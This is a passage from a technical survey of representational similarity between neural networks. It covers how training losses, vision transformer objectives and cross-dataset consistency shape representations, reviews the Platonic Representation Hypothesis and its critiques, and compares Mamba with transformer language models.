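where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance between images of one class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all images. When every class has the same number of images, $R^2$ equals the CKA between the representation and the labels, with a cosine kernel. The table gives five of the nine losses. Its last column is the accuracy of a simple classifier trained to recognise car models from the network's unchanged features.

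| Loss | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Class separation $R^2$ | Accuracy on car models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 |
| Dropout before the last layer | 77.5 | 0.461 | 54.7 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 |

These networks are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, yet their last layers are organised very differently. Across all nine losses, networks with greater class separation tended to do worse on other datasets (rank correlation −0.93). Kornblith, Chen and colleagues describe such features as overfitted to the classes used in training rather than to the individual images. The exception was a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which are also ImageNet classes, where slightly greater separation helped.

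Changing a single hyperparameter can have as large an effect as changing the loss. Raising the temperature of cosine softmax from 0.01 to 0.08 increased $R^2$ from 0.236 to 0.770 and reduced accuracy at classifying car models from 62.9% to 25.7%. Two supervised models can therefore differ considerably in their final layers.

### Layer by layer in vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) can combine distant parts of an image at any depth, so the training objective can have more influence on how it processes the image. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues compared six ViTs with the same 12-layer design. One was trained on class labels and another was CLIP. MoCo v3 and DINO learned by matching different views of the same image, and MAE and BEiT learned by reconstructing masked parts of an image.

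The early layers of all six models had much in common, with many far-reaching attention heads in the first layers and more local attention around layers 3 to 6. By those layers, the attention of the best heads overlapped with the main object about as well as in any later layer. Every model also had heads in which each patch attends to a neighbour at a fixed offset, such as the patch directly to its left. These heads let a transformer detect that two features occur side by side in a particular order, which a convolutional filter does automatically.

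The models diverged in the middle and late layers. Attention became global again in the models trained with labels, captions or matched views, but MAE and BEiT kept a mixture of local and global heads. Class information also appeared earlier in DINO and MoCo than in the other models. It declined in the last layers of BEiT, because those layers have to turn the representation back into a prediction of the hidden patches. MAE's last encoder layer does not have to do this, since a separate decoder makes the prediction and is discarded after training.

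Walmer and colleagues found that the similarity between the models' last layers depended on which tokens they compared. With CKA on the CLS tokens, MoCo and DINO were very similar to each other and fairly similar to the label-trained model and CLIP. On the patch tokens, the label-trained model and CLIP had little in common, while MAE was highly similar to MoCo and DINO. MAE's CLS token was as similar to those of MoCo and DINO as to BEiT's, although no part of MAE's loss applies to that token. The models were not all trained on the same data, so these groupings reflect data as well as objective.

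*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) removed that confound by comparing MoCo v3 with SimMIM, a masked-reconstruction method, in the same ViT trained on ImageNet. Attention in MoCo's later layers reached much further than in SimMIM's and became nearly the same for every patch, so that even patches in opposite corners attended to the outline of the object. SimMIM's attention stayed local and depended on the patch.

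As a result, the two networks spread out their representations differently. At each layer, Park and colleagues measured the variance among patches of one image and the variance among whole images. MoCo's layers moved images apart but barely separated the patches within an image, and sometimes drew them together. Most of SimMIM's layers did the reverse. MoCo relied more on low spatial frequencies, which carry overall shape, and SimMIM on high ones, which carry fine texture. When an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, MoCo relied on shape even more than a ViT trained with labels did. Park and colleagues also report that later layers matter most in contrastive models and early layers in masked ones.

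Park and colleagues describe what networks learn from the two objectives as opposite, but this can be compatible with the high CKA between MAE and MoCo because the measurements concern different things. Linear CKA depends mostly on the largest directions of variance, so two models can score highly while differing in how they treat texture or neighbouring patches. In MAE, a separate decoder also does part of the reconstruction, whereas SimMIM's last few layers behave like a decoder. Park and colleagues did not compute a similarity score between their two networks, so their results show what differs but not by how much.

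Among methods that match views, the exact loss seems to matter less. *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (2022) compares methods that push the representations of different images apart with methods that keep output units from duplicating each other. CKA was about as high between two methods as between two runs of one method. According to the paper, Gwilliam and Shrivastava found low CKA between self-supervised methods in the same year, so the result may depend on how carefully each method is tuned.

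### Masked and next-token prediction in text

A language model can also learn by restoring hidden tokens, as BERT does, or by predicting the next token, as the GPT models do. For a text with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and a set $M$ of hidden positions, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}}=-\sum_{t\in M}\log p(x_t\mid x_{\text{visible}}),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}=-\sum_t\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

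A masked model can use the text on both sides of a token, while a next-token model can use only what comes before. In the sentences "The bank was steep" and "The bank was closed", a next-token model must give "bank" identical activations, because the word that settles its meaning comes later. A masked model can give the two occurrences different activations. The nearest neighbours of "bank" could therefore differ between the models even if both had learned the same facts about English. Comparing the last token of each text removes this difference, but the two losses still train that token's representation for different predictions.

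The 24 language models that Wolfram and Schein compared all learned by next-token prediction, as did the Pythia models and Mamba, so we can infer little about masked models from their similarity. If masked language models behave like BEiT and SimMIM, their last layers should return to representing individual tokens, and they might agree with next-token models more in the middle layers than at the end. A fair test would require training both kinds of model on the same text with otherwise identical transformers, since BERT and the GPT models also differ in data and size.

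### Similar and consistently similar

Most of these comparisons used images close to the training data, but two models that represent everyday photographs similarly may represent satellite images differently. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) tested how consistent the similarity scores between models are across sets of images. It compared 64 vision models with between 12 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Thirty learned from labels, 20 by self-supervision and 14 from images with captions; 24 were convolutional and 40 were transformers. The 23 test datasets included varied photographs such as ImageNet, single-topic collections such as flowers or aircraft, medical and satellite images, and images of textures.

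For each dataset $A$, they computed linear CKA between the final representations of every pair of models on up to 10,000 images, and collected the scores in a list $s_A$. With 64 models, the list has 2,016 entries. The consistency between two datasets is the ordinary correlation between their lists:

$$\rho_{AB}=\text{corr}(s_A,s_B),\qquad s_A=\big(\text{CKA}(Z_A^{f},Z_A^{g})\big)_{\text{all pairs } f,g}$$

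where $Z_A^f$ is model $f$'s representation of dataset $A$. Consistency is high when the pairs that are most alike on one dataset are also most alike on the other, even if all the scores rise or fall together. The average over all pairs of datasets was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The same calculation for a subset of the models shows how consistent that group is.

A group can be very similar without being consistent. Suppose two families have three models each, which gives three pairs per family, and we measure CKA on photographs of flowers and of aircraft:

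| | Flowers | Aircraft | Average similarity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family P | 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 | 0.92, 0.90, 0.91 | 0.91 | −0.5 |
| Family Q | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.45 | 1 |

The models in family P are almost identical to one another on both datasets, but tiny changes in their similarity scores reorder the pairs, so the correlation between datasets is negative. The models in family Q are much less similar, but the pairs that are most alike on flowers are also the most alike on aircraft.

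Ciernik and colleagues found that image-text models were the most similar to one another. Self-supervised models were less alike, but their similarities, both to one another and to other kinds of models, were the most consistent across datasets. Similarities between supervised and image-text models were the least consistent. Consistency was about the same for convolutional networks and transformers, and somewhat higher for pairs of models of similar size than for pairs of different sizes.

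The high similarity of the image-text models has several possible causes. They share nearly the same loss, and captions from different sources tend to name the same objects and scenes, which may lead the models to keep the same information. But 12 of the 14 are also ViTs, and nine were trained on a LAION collection of web images or on a dataset that includes one. None were trained on ImageNet alone. The self-supervised models' training tasks vary far more, from solving jigsaw puzzles and detecting rotations to matching views and filling in patches. Shared data and a narrow range of methods may therefore explain the image-text models' similarity as much as language does. Separating these causes requires models trained with different objectives on the same images, such as those in the Taskonomy and SLIP collections.

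### Do learned categories limit consistency?

Ciernik and colleagues suggest that supervised and image-text models fit their features to the semantic categories they learn, so their similarity to other models changes on images without those categories. Self-supervised models are trained without such categories and may represent unfamiliar images more evenly. The loss experiments by Kornblith, Chen and colleagues support the first half of this explanation, since features that separated the training classes more strongly were less useful for other classes.

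The second half of that claim needs qualification, because self-supervised models also learn categories to some extent. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, compared models with people's judgements of 1,854 objects. Their method tries to match each object in a model to the same object in the human judgements, using only the distances between objects within each. It matched about 20% of objects correctly for the best CLIP models, but did no better than chance for self-supervised models. It still placed the self-supervised models' objects in the right broad category, such as animals or vehicles, more often than chance. If categories limit consistency, finer categories are probably responsible.

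Several results reported by Ciernik and colleagues do not fit the explanation well. If unfamiliar categories were the problem, supervised and image-text models should be least consistent with each other on medical, satellite and texture images, but they were less consistent on natural photographs. A smaller test compared four convolutional architectures trained on ImageNet with the same four trained on Places365, a collection of labelled scenes. The scene models learned categories that most of the test datasets lack, yet they were more consistent than the ImageNet models. Four models form only six pairs, so this is weak evidence, but it counts against the explanation and shows that training data affects consistency even when the objective stays the same.

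Another possible explanation, which Ciernik and colleagues raise, is that they compared different kinds of layer. Researchers often train self-supervised networks with extra layers on top, then remove those layers before using the network. The representations compared from these networks may therefore lie further from the loss than a classifier's last hidden layer. This is plausible because the effects of the loss in the ResNet experiments were concentrated in the last few blocks. Repeating the analysis a few blocks earlier in the supervised networks would test this explanation. If their consistency rose to the level of the self-supervised models, the choice of layer would explain much of the gap.

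The variety of self-supervised tasks may matter even more, because of how correlation works. Suppose each pair of models has a fixed underlying similarity, and each dataset adds an independent random shift to it. Write $\sigma_{\text{pairs}}^2$ for the variance of the underlying similarities across pairs and $\sigma_{\text{data}}^2$ for the variance of the shifts. The expected consistency is then

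$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_{\text{pairs}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{pairs}}^2+\sigma_{\text{data}}^2}$$

If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.05, a group whose similarities also have a standard deviation of 0.05 gets a consistency of 0.5. A group with a standard deviation of 0.20 gets 0.94, although its scores are no more stable across datasets. A mixture of jigsaw, rotation and view-matching models will contain both very similar and very dissimilar pairs, which raises its consistency, while the image-text models have a lower consistency because they are all much alike.

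As a control, Ciernik and colleagues took six single models, a 50-layer ResNet and a large ViT for each type of objective, and measured how consistently each resembled the models in every group across datasets. All six had the most consistent relations with the self-supervised group, so neither architecture nor size explains the result. But the self-supervised group was just as varied in this test, so its variety could still explain the result. A single model will resemble some members of a varied group far more than others on every dataset, which produces a high correlation.

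Variety cannot fully explain the differences in consistency, since the supervised group also contains very different architectures and still had low consistency. Its scores change more from one dataset to another. Many supervised models, for example, were highly similar on photographs of pets but not on ImageNet. Their low consistency therefore reflects real instability, which learned categories or the choice of layer could cause. Some groups of image-text models, by contrast, had stable scores across datasets, so their lower consistency may come mostly from their narrow range. The ranking also depends on the measure. Under a version of CKA that emphasises local similarity, supervised models were more consistent among themselves than image-text models were, though the objective still mattered more than architecture or size.

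Ciernik and colleagues also checked whether models with similar representations perform equally well. On most of the single-topic datasets, pairs with higher CKA had smaller differences in accuracy. On ImageNet the relation was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations. The researchers suggest that a network can identify the class in several ways when photographs are varied and have rich backgrounds, but has fewer options when it must tell one kind of flower from another.

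## The 2024 claim that more capable models are more alike

By 2024, researchers had shown many times that separately trained networks can have similar representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) went further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, arguing that models agree more as they become more capable, even when they differ in architecture, objective and data. They also proposed that all sufficiently capable models would approach a single statistical model of the world behind the training data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by the shadows they cast on a wall, as models know the world only through training data.

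The claim about agreement could be true even if the claim about the endpoint is false. Capable models might resemble each other because they all rely on the same shortcuts, without representing the world accurately. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues already discussed the possibility that successful networks are all alike, calling it the "Anna Karenina scenario" after Tolstoy's line about happy families.

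Much of the earlier evidence came from model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another through a small trained layer. If the combined network works well, the two representations are compatible. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on Places-365, and Bansal and colleagues later stitched supervised networks to self-supervised ones. Kornblith and colleagues had found that agreement rises with width, but only among networks of one design. Huh and colleagues asked whether it also rises with general capability across very different models.

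### Seventy-eight vision models

They used 78 existing models:

| Architecture | Models | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, from tiny to giant | 17 | class labels, masked reconstruction, DINO or CLIP, some with further training on ImageNet labels |
| ResNet-50 | 11 | contrastive learning on ImageNet, Places-365 or one of nine synthetic image sets |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | none (random weights) |
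| ResNet-18 | 49 | one contrastive loss, on a 100-class part of ImageNet, Places-365 or one of 47 other realistic and synthetic image sets |

To score capability, they used the 19 classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), which range from ordinary photographs to specialised images. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on the model's unchanged representations, using at most 10,000 training images. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78 models. If the best model scored 90%, for example, the others needed at least 72%.

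They then grouped the models by their performance on the benchmark and measured agreement within each group. For every pair of models, they computed mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap with $k=10$ on 1,000 validation images from Places-365. Unrelated representations would score about 0.01 on this measure. Average overlap was higher in the groups that solved more tasks. Huh and colleagues also drew a map that placed models closer together the more neighbours they shared. The capable models formed a tight cluster, while the weak ones were scattered.

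The mix of models makes this result hard to attribute to capability. Of the 78 models, 56 were ResNets trained on image sets other than ImageNet and Places-365, and many of those sets were synthetic. Most of the weakest models were probably among these ResNets, while the strongest were probably vision transformers trained on large collections of real photographs. If so, models within the strong groups were also more alike in training data and architecture than models within the weak groups.

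Training data alone could produce the trend. Suppose that two models trained on photographs always share 40% of their neighbours and every other pair shares 10%, whatever their capability. If two of ten weak models were trained on photographs, only one of the 45 pairs shares 40%, and the average overlap is 11%. If nine of ten strong models were trained on photographs, 36 of the 45 pairs share 40%, and the average is 34%. The strong group's average overlap is about three times the weak group's, even though capability has no effect on overlap in this example.

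*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* found a weak link between accuracy and similarity on ImageNet. It used a narrower selection of models than the 2024 study, leaving out those trained on synthetic or specialised images and any trained on less data than ImageNet. It also used CKA and compared differences in accuracy instead of levels of capability, so it does not contradict the 2024 result. However, it raises the possibility that the 2024 trend depends heavily on the least capable models.

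The choice of measure also mattered. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality (type of data, such as images or text). They switched to a nearest-neighbour measure, arguing that a measure need not capture exactly how different two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. This is reasonable, but it narrows the claim to local similarity.

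### Images and captions

To compare language models with vision models, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision transformers and the captions to language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Gröger and colleagues, who later followed the same protocol, counted 204 pairs of models. For each pair, Huh and colleagues compared the layers of one model with those of the other and kept the highest neighbour overlap.

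Overlap rose roughly linearly with the language models' ability to predict text, and better vision models also agreed more with the language models. CLIP, which learns from captions, agreed most, but its agreement fell after further training on ImageNet labels. The highest scores were only about 0.16, which means an image and its caption shared, on average, between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 neighbours expected by chance.

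These scores depended on how the researchers summarised each caption. Averaging the activations of all its tokens produced the reported trend, while using only the last token gave no strong sign of agreement. After Gröger and colleagues corrected the scores for chance, the trend largely disappeared for global measures but remained for neighbour overlap.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 55 language models, many of them newer. When capability was measured by reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, agreement with the vision model DINOv2 levelled off among the strongest models. On two of the measures closest to next-token prediction, the trend of agreement rising with capability partly continued. Whether more capable models are more alike therefore also depends on how one defines capability.

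### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues offered three explanations for the trend. They argued for them from earlier work and did not train models to test them.

The multitask scaling hypothesis applies the contravariance principle to the number of tasks. Fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve a few, so models that solve many tasks should be more alike. Huh and colleagues count each training example as a further constraint, so more data should also make representations more similar. Objectives that set many tasks at once, such as next-token prediction or contrastive learning, should have a stronger effect than classification into a fixed set of labels. Architecture should matter little when the tasks have few solutions. Networks that memorise shuffled labels solve a demanding task but still differ in their later layers, so difficulty alone does not make representations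 similar.

According to the capacity hypothesis, each objective has a best representation, and larger models are more likely to be able to express it. Small models fall short of it in different ways. Given enough data, larger models trained on the same objective should therefore learn more similar representations, even across architectures. Models trained on different objectives should become more similar only if those objectives have similar best solutions. For example, making a classifier and a masked-reconstruction model larger might leave their last layers as different as before.

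The simplicity bias hypothesis holds that deep networks favour simple solutions, and do so more strongly as they get larger. This would explain why larger models become more alike even though they can fit the same data in more ways. If the hypothesis is right, explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, should also make models more alike. Consistent with this, Nguyen and colleagues found that Shake-Shake regularisation made large ResNets from different seeds more alike. The prediction is less certain across architectures, because a solution that is simple for a convolutional network may be complicated for a transformer.

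All three hypotheses predict that agreement rises with scale, so a rising trend among released models cannot show which is right. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to vary the number of tasks at a fixed model size, vary model size with the tasks fixed and plentiful data, or vary the regularisation with the tasks and model size fixed.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on one, two or three of seven geometric tasks, such as giving the distance between two cities or the area of a triangle. The tasks were based on the coordinates of 5,075 real cities, but the models saw only the cities' code numbers and the answers, never the coordinates. Park then computed CKA between models that had no task in common.

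Average CKA was higher for models trained on two tasks than for those trained on one. In layers 4 to 6, it levelled off at about 0.85 for two and three tasks. Higher accuracy cannot explain the increase, because the single-task models were about as accurate on their own tasks. The exception was one task that no model learned alone, which Park left out of the averages. The result is good evidence for the multitask hypothesis, but the case was favourable because every task depended on the same two coordinates, so a single map of the cities could serve them all. Real tasks may have no such common basis. The models also shared an architecture, so the experiment does not show whether training on more tasks would make different architectures learn similar representations.

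### Objections and replies

Huh and colleagues themselves raised the objection that a score of 0.16 is low on a scale that ends at 1. They asked whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences, and left the question open.

Koepke and colleagues tested this by searching for neighbours among many more images and captions. With $k=10$, the overlap between DINOv2 and an OpenLLaMA model was 0.135 among the original 1,024 pairs and 0.008 among 15 million. Two models of the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure does not force scores down to zero. When $k$ grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap between images and text stayed stable. Vision and language models therefore form similar broad groups but rarely place the same items closest together within a group. Most of the gap comes from real differences in how they arrange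 items at this finer level.

Another objection is that models may be alike because researchers build them in similar ways. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and that available hardware favours certain designs, but they offered no test that would remove these influences. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that stronger models trained on the same dataset might also agree because they are better at learning its quirks. Agreement between models trained on different datasets is better evidence that they have learned something about the world, and agreement between vision and language models is better still.

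The image-text experiment partly answers the objection about shared data, since the language models learned without images. But people choose which photographs to put online and write the text around them, so both kinds of data reflect human choices as well as the world. Alexei Efros, a co-author of *Back into Plato's Cave*, told Quanta Magazine that Wikipedia's images and captions contain similar information by design. Christopher Wolfram, who had worked with Schein to compare 24 language models, warned that a result on one dataset may not hold on others. Phillip Isola, the senior author of the 2024 paper, replied that cases of agreement explain more than cases of disagreement. That is a good reason to study agreement, but it doesn't show how common agreement is.

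The objection about information found in only one modality goes to the paper's mathematical argument. Huh and colleagues imagine a world of separate events, each of which has exactly one image and one description. A contrastive model learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from randomly paired ones. Under certain conditions, its best representation $f$ satisfies

$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c$$

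where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that two observations occur together and $c$ is a constant. If red and orange appear together three times as often as chance predicts, their dot product is $\log 3$, or about 1.1, above the constant. Replacing each event with its image or its description leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same table of dot products.

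Real observations lose information. A sentence cannot convey everything about watching a solar eclipse, and no photograph can fully express a belief in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues replied that the information shared by both inputs and the capacity of each model limit how closely representations can agree, but that this limit may not matter much in practice. In a preliminary test, they used a language model to shorten very detailed image descriptions to various lengths. Representations of the longer captions agreed better with those of the images.

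Koepke and colleagues extended this test with ImageNet photographs and generated captions of up to 500 words. Agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words, when it was still well below the agreement between two vision models. Detail missing from captions therefore explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

Huh and colleagues also limited their claim to models that perform well on many tasks. A system that only predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that only keeps a car in its lane, even if both perform well.

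### Separating capability from size, data and shared practice

The most capable released models are usually also large and trained on a lot of data, using methods that many laboratories share. Comparing more released models cannot separate the effects of these factors if they keep occurring together.

One way to separate them is to follow a single model through training, since it becomes more capable while its size and architecture stay fixed. Kapoor and colleagues found that agreement plateaus early, which suggests that capability gained late in training adds little to agreement, although the early gains could still contribute.

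Another test would be to train networks of the same size on the same data and objective, but to different levels of accuracy. The researcher would need to vary accuracy in several ways, because a setting such as the learning rate can itself make networks alike. A researcher could also hold capability fixed by choosing models with similar scores on a broad benchmark such as VTAB, then compare pairs that share training data with pairs that do not. If the pairs with shared data were more alike, capability could not be the reason.

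Raugel and Szafraniec (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained DINOv3 vision transformers from scratch. To separate the effects of different factors, they varied model size, amount of training and type of image, including everyday scenes, satellite pictures and biological images. Each factor affected how closely the models resembled human brain activity, and the factors interacted. Comparing the same models with one another could test whether capability itself makes models alike. If it does, a strong model trained on everyday scenes and a strong one trained on satellite pictures should be more alike than two weak models trained on those same two types of image, at every model size.

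## Transformers against state-space and recurrent language models

The language models that Huh and colleagues compared with vision models were all transformers, and so were the 24 that Wolfram and Schein matched layer by layer. The similarity between these models' representations could therefore come from attention. Researchers can test this with state-space models such as Mamba, which predict text about as well as transformers of similar size but don't use attention. Mamba is easy to compare with Pythia, a transformer, because both were trained on the Pile, a large collection of text, and both divide text into the same tokens.

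### How each design carries information forward

Attention in a language model works as it does in a vision transformer, except that each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The model keeps a key and a value for every token it has processed, so its memory grows with the length of the text. It can access a token 1,000 positions back as directly as the previous one.

A recurrent network has a state of fixed size and updates it at every token. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the update is

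$$s_t=f_t\odot s_{t-1}+i_t\odot u_t,\qquad y_t=o_t\odot\tanh(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state after token $t$, $u_t$ is the new input after some processing, $y_t$ is the output and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ have entries between 0 and 1, which set how much of the old state to keep, how much input to add and how much to pass on. They depend on the current token and on the previous output.

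Mamba also has a fixed-size state, with the update

$$h_t=e^{\Delta_t A}\,h_{t-1}+\Delta_t B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t^{\top}h_t$$

Here $A$ contains learned negative decay rates, while $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend only on the current token's representation $x_t$. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) explain $\Delta_t$ as a selection gate. A high value nearly resets the state in favour of the current token, and a low value preserves the old state. With $A=-1$, for example, a gate of 0.1 keeps about 90% of the old state and a gate of 3 keeps about 5%.

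Mamba's update resembles attention more closely when written as a weighted sum over earlier tokens. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, do this for Mamba2, a later version. If one head has decay rate $\lambda$, the weight of token $j$ at a later position $t$ is

$$w_{tj}=\Delta_j\,(C_t\cdot B_j)\,e^{-\lambda(\Delta_{j+1}+\dots+\Delta_t)}$$

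The product $C_t\cdot B_j$ acts like the match between a query and a key. The exponential, which has no counterpart in attention, shrinks a token's weight each time the model reads another token. With $\lambda=1$ and gates of 0.1, a token 20 positions back has about 14% of its original weight.

*Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models* (Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2024) expresses attention, a simplified LSTM and Mamba as state updates of the same form. In this form, the simplified LSTM stores one number per input channel and Mamba stores several. Standard attention would need an infinitely large state because the exponential of a query–key product expands into an infinite series.

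### Why the residual stream allows a comparison

These memories have such different forms that comparing them directly would be difficult. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compare the residual stream instead, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output:

$$x_{l+1}=x_l+F_l(x_l)$$

The function $F_l$ is a transformer block in Pythia and a Mamba block in Mamba, but both models produce one such vector per token after every block. They also use the same tokenizer, so row $i$ of each activation matrix corresponds to the same token.

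A Mamba block performs the functions of both an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and Mamba has about twice as many blocks as a Pythia model of similar size. Researchers therefore compare the two at equal relative depth rather than block by block. The comparison leaves out the state $h_t$. Two models could have similar residual streams even if they stored earlier text in very different ways.

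### Matching features with sparse autoencoders

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, looked for individual features that Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M share. They first correlated each Pythia neuron with its closest equivalent in Mamba and found almost no similarity.

They then trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after each block, 12 for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector into a longer list of feature activations and reconstructs the vector from them. A penalty on the feature activations keeps most of them at zero, so each feature tends to respond to something specific. Here, each vector had 768 entries and each list had 24,576.

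Next, they ran both models on a million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature with the highest correlation:

$$\rho_i=\max_j\,\text{corr}\big(v_i^{\text{Pythia}},\,v_j^{\text{Mamba}}\big)$$

where $v_i$ lists the activations of feature $i$ over all the tokens. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95, and the average was 0.74.

Two reference comparisons help interpret that average. Features from a second set of autoencoders, trained on the same Pythia model but with a different autoencoder seed, matched at 0.81 on average, so even comparing a model with itself gives a score well below 1. Features from a Pythia model trained with another seed matched at 0.76. Changing the model's seed lowered the average by 0.05, and changing the architecture lowered it by only another 0.02. For more than 60% of features, the match in Mamba was about as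 good as the match in the other Pythia model.

The effect of architecture may be slightly larger than this, because Pythia features had more possible matches in Mamba, and a larger pool tends to raise the best score. Mamba has twice as many blocks, so each Pythia feature had 589,824 possible matches in it, compared with 294,912 in another 12-layer Pythia.

Simple features also matched better than complex ones, a difference the average does not show. Most features with correlations near 1 responded to a single token, such as one punctuation mark or word ending. A model of any architecture can supply such a feature if it preserves the identity of the current token. Features for more abstract patterns usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear meaning. Complex features also matched less well between the two Pythia seeds, so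 the comparison with the seed baseline is more informative than the 30% figure.

Matched features usually appeared at the same relative depth, with layer $l$ of Pythia corresponding to about layer $2l$ of Mamba. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments on RWKV, another recurrent language model, and the results supported the same conclusion. They also found that Transformers and Mamba continue repeated sequences in a similar way, although Mamba writes a token's information into its state only when it reads the next token.

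### A claim of 99.98% agreement

A newer study reports much stronger agreement. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They recorded only whether each feature was active on a token, and scored pairs of features by their Jaccard similarity:

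$$J(m,p)=\frac{\text{tokens on which both features are active}}{\text{tokens on which at least one is active}}$$

A Mamba feature counted as aligned if its highest score against any of Pythia's 32,768 features was above 0.35. Of Mamba's 12,288 features, 12,285 met this threshold. The other three are the 0.02% described as diverging.

However, the matching rule does not support such a strong conclusion. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the scores, which ran from 0.234 to 0.411. If two features are active equally often, a score of 0.35 means that each is active on only about 52% of the tokens that activate the other. Even the best match in the study would reach only 58%. These scores do not fit the paper's description of the two models as having "virtually identical latent geometries".

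The study also lacks a chance baseline, as its authors acknowledge. Two unrelated features that are each active on a share $q$ of tokens have an expected score of about $q/(2-q)$. The expected score is 0.005 for features active on 1% of tokens, but 0.38 for features active on 55%, which would count as aligned. Sparse features should be active on far fewer tokens than that, but Nagaraj and colleagues counted every activation above zero and did not report how often the features were active. The narrow range of scores also raises doubt, because the matches Wang and colleagues found ranged from very poor to almost perfect.

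Of the three diverging features, one responds most strongly to the "External links" heading in Wikipedia articles, another to separators in web addresses, and the third to a mixture of web addresses, hyphens and capitals. The Pythia feature closest to the third responds specifically to times in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine unrelated formatting patterns in one feature. However, the Mamba autoencoder's smaller dictionary could have the same effect, and the example covers only one pair of features.

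Nagaraj and colleagues describe their study as the first large-scale comparison of this kind, but Wang and colleagues published one in 2024, which Nagaraj and colleagues cite as concurrent work. The newer study uses ten times as many tokens but covers only one layer per model, while the earlier one covers every layer. The earlier study's result is more reliable because it has seed baselines.

### One dominant direction or many

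Two models can share features but differ greatly in how much variance those features account for. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz measured how variance is distributed in two transformers, Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B, and two state-space models of matching size, Mamba-1.4B and FalconMamba-7B. They also included Jamba2, a three-billion-parameter hybrid of Mamba and attention layers. They computed three quantities for every layer, using about 500,000 tokens of educational web text.

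Effective rank estimates how many directions a representation uses. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the activation matrix, which measure its extent along each direction, then

$$r_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while values of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.2. IsoScore measures how evenly the variance is spread across the available dimensions, and a score of 1 means the spread is perfectly even. The last quantity is the share of variance along the first principal component.

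The state-space models had a higher effective rank than transformers of the same size in all but the final layers. They also had higher IsoScores and a much smaller share of variance on the first component. The transformers were strongly anisotropic, meaning their representations varied mostly along one or a few directions. Llama 3 and Qwen2 showed the same pattern.

Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, found a similar contrast when they averaged the token activations of each short text. In the middle layers of four transformers, the first two components accounted for 98% to 99.8% of the variance. In Mamba they accounted for 10% to 20%, rising to 56% in the final layer.

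Jamba2 shows how attention and Mamba layers affect a single network. After each attention layer, effective rank fell and the first component's share of variance rose, and the following Mamba layers gradually reversed both changes. The paper's text also reports that attention layers increase IsoScore, but by the paper's own definition that would mean a more even spread, which contradicts the claimed shift towards anisotropy. "Increase" may be a slip, since the figure caption mentions only the rise in the first component's share. The changes in effective rank and the first component's share are enough to support the conclusion that attention concentrates the variance in Jamba2.

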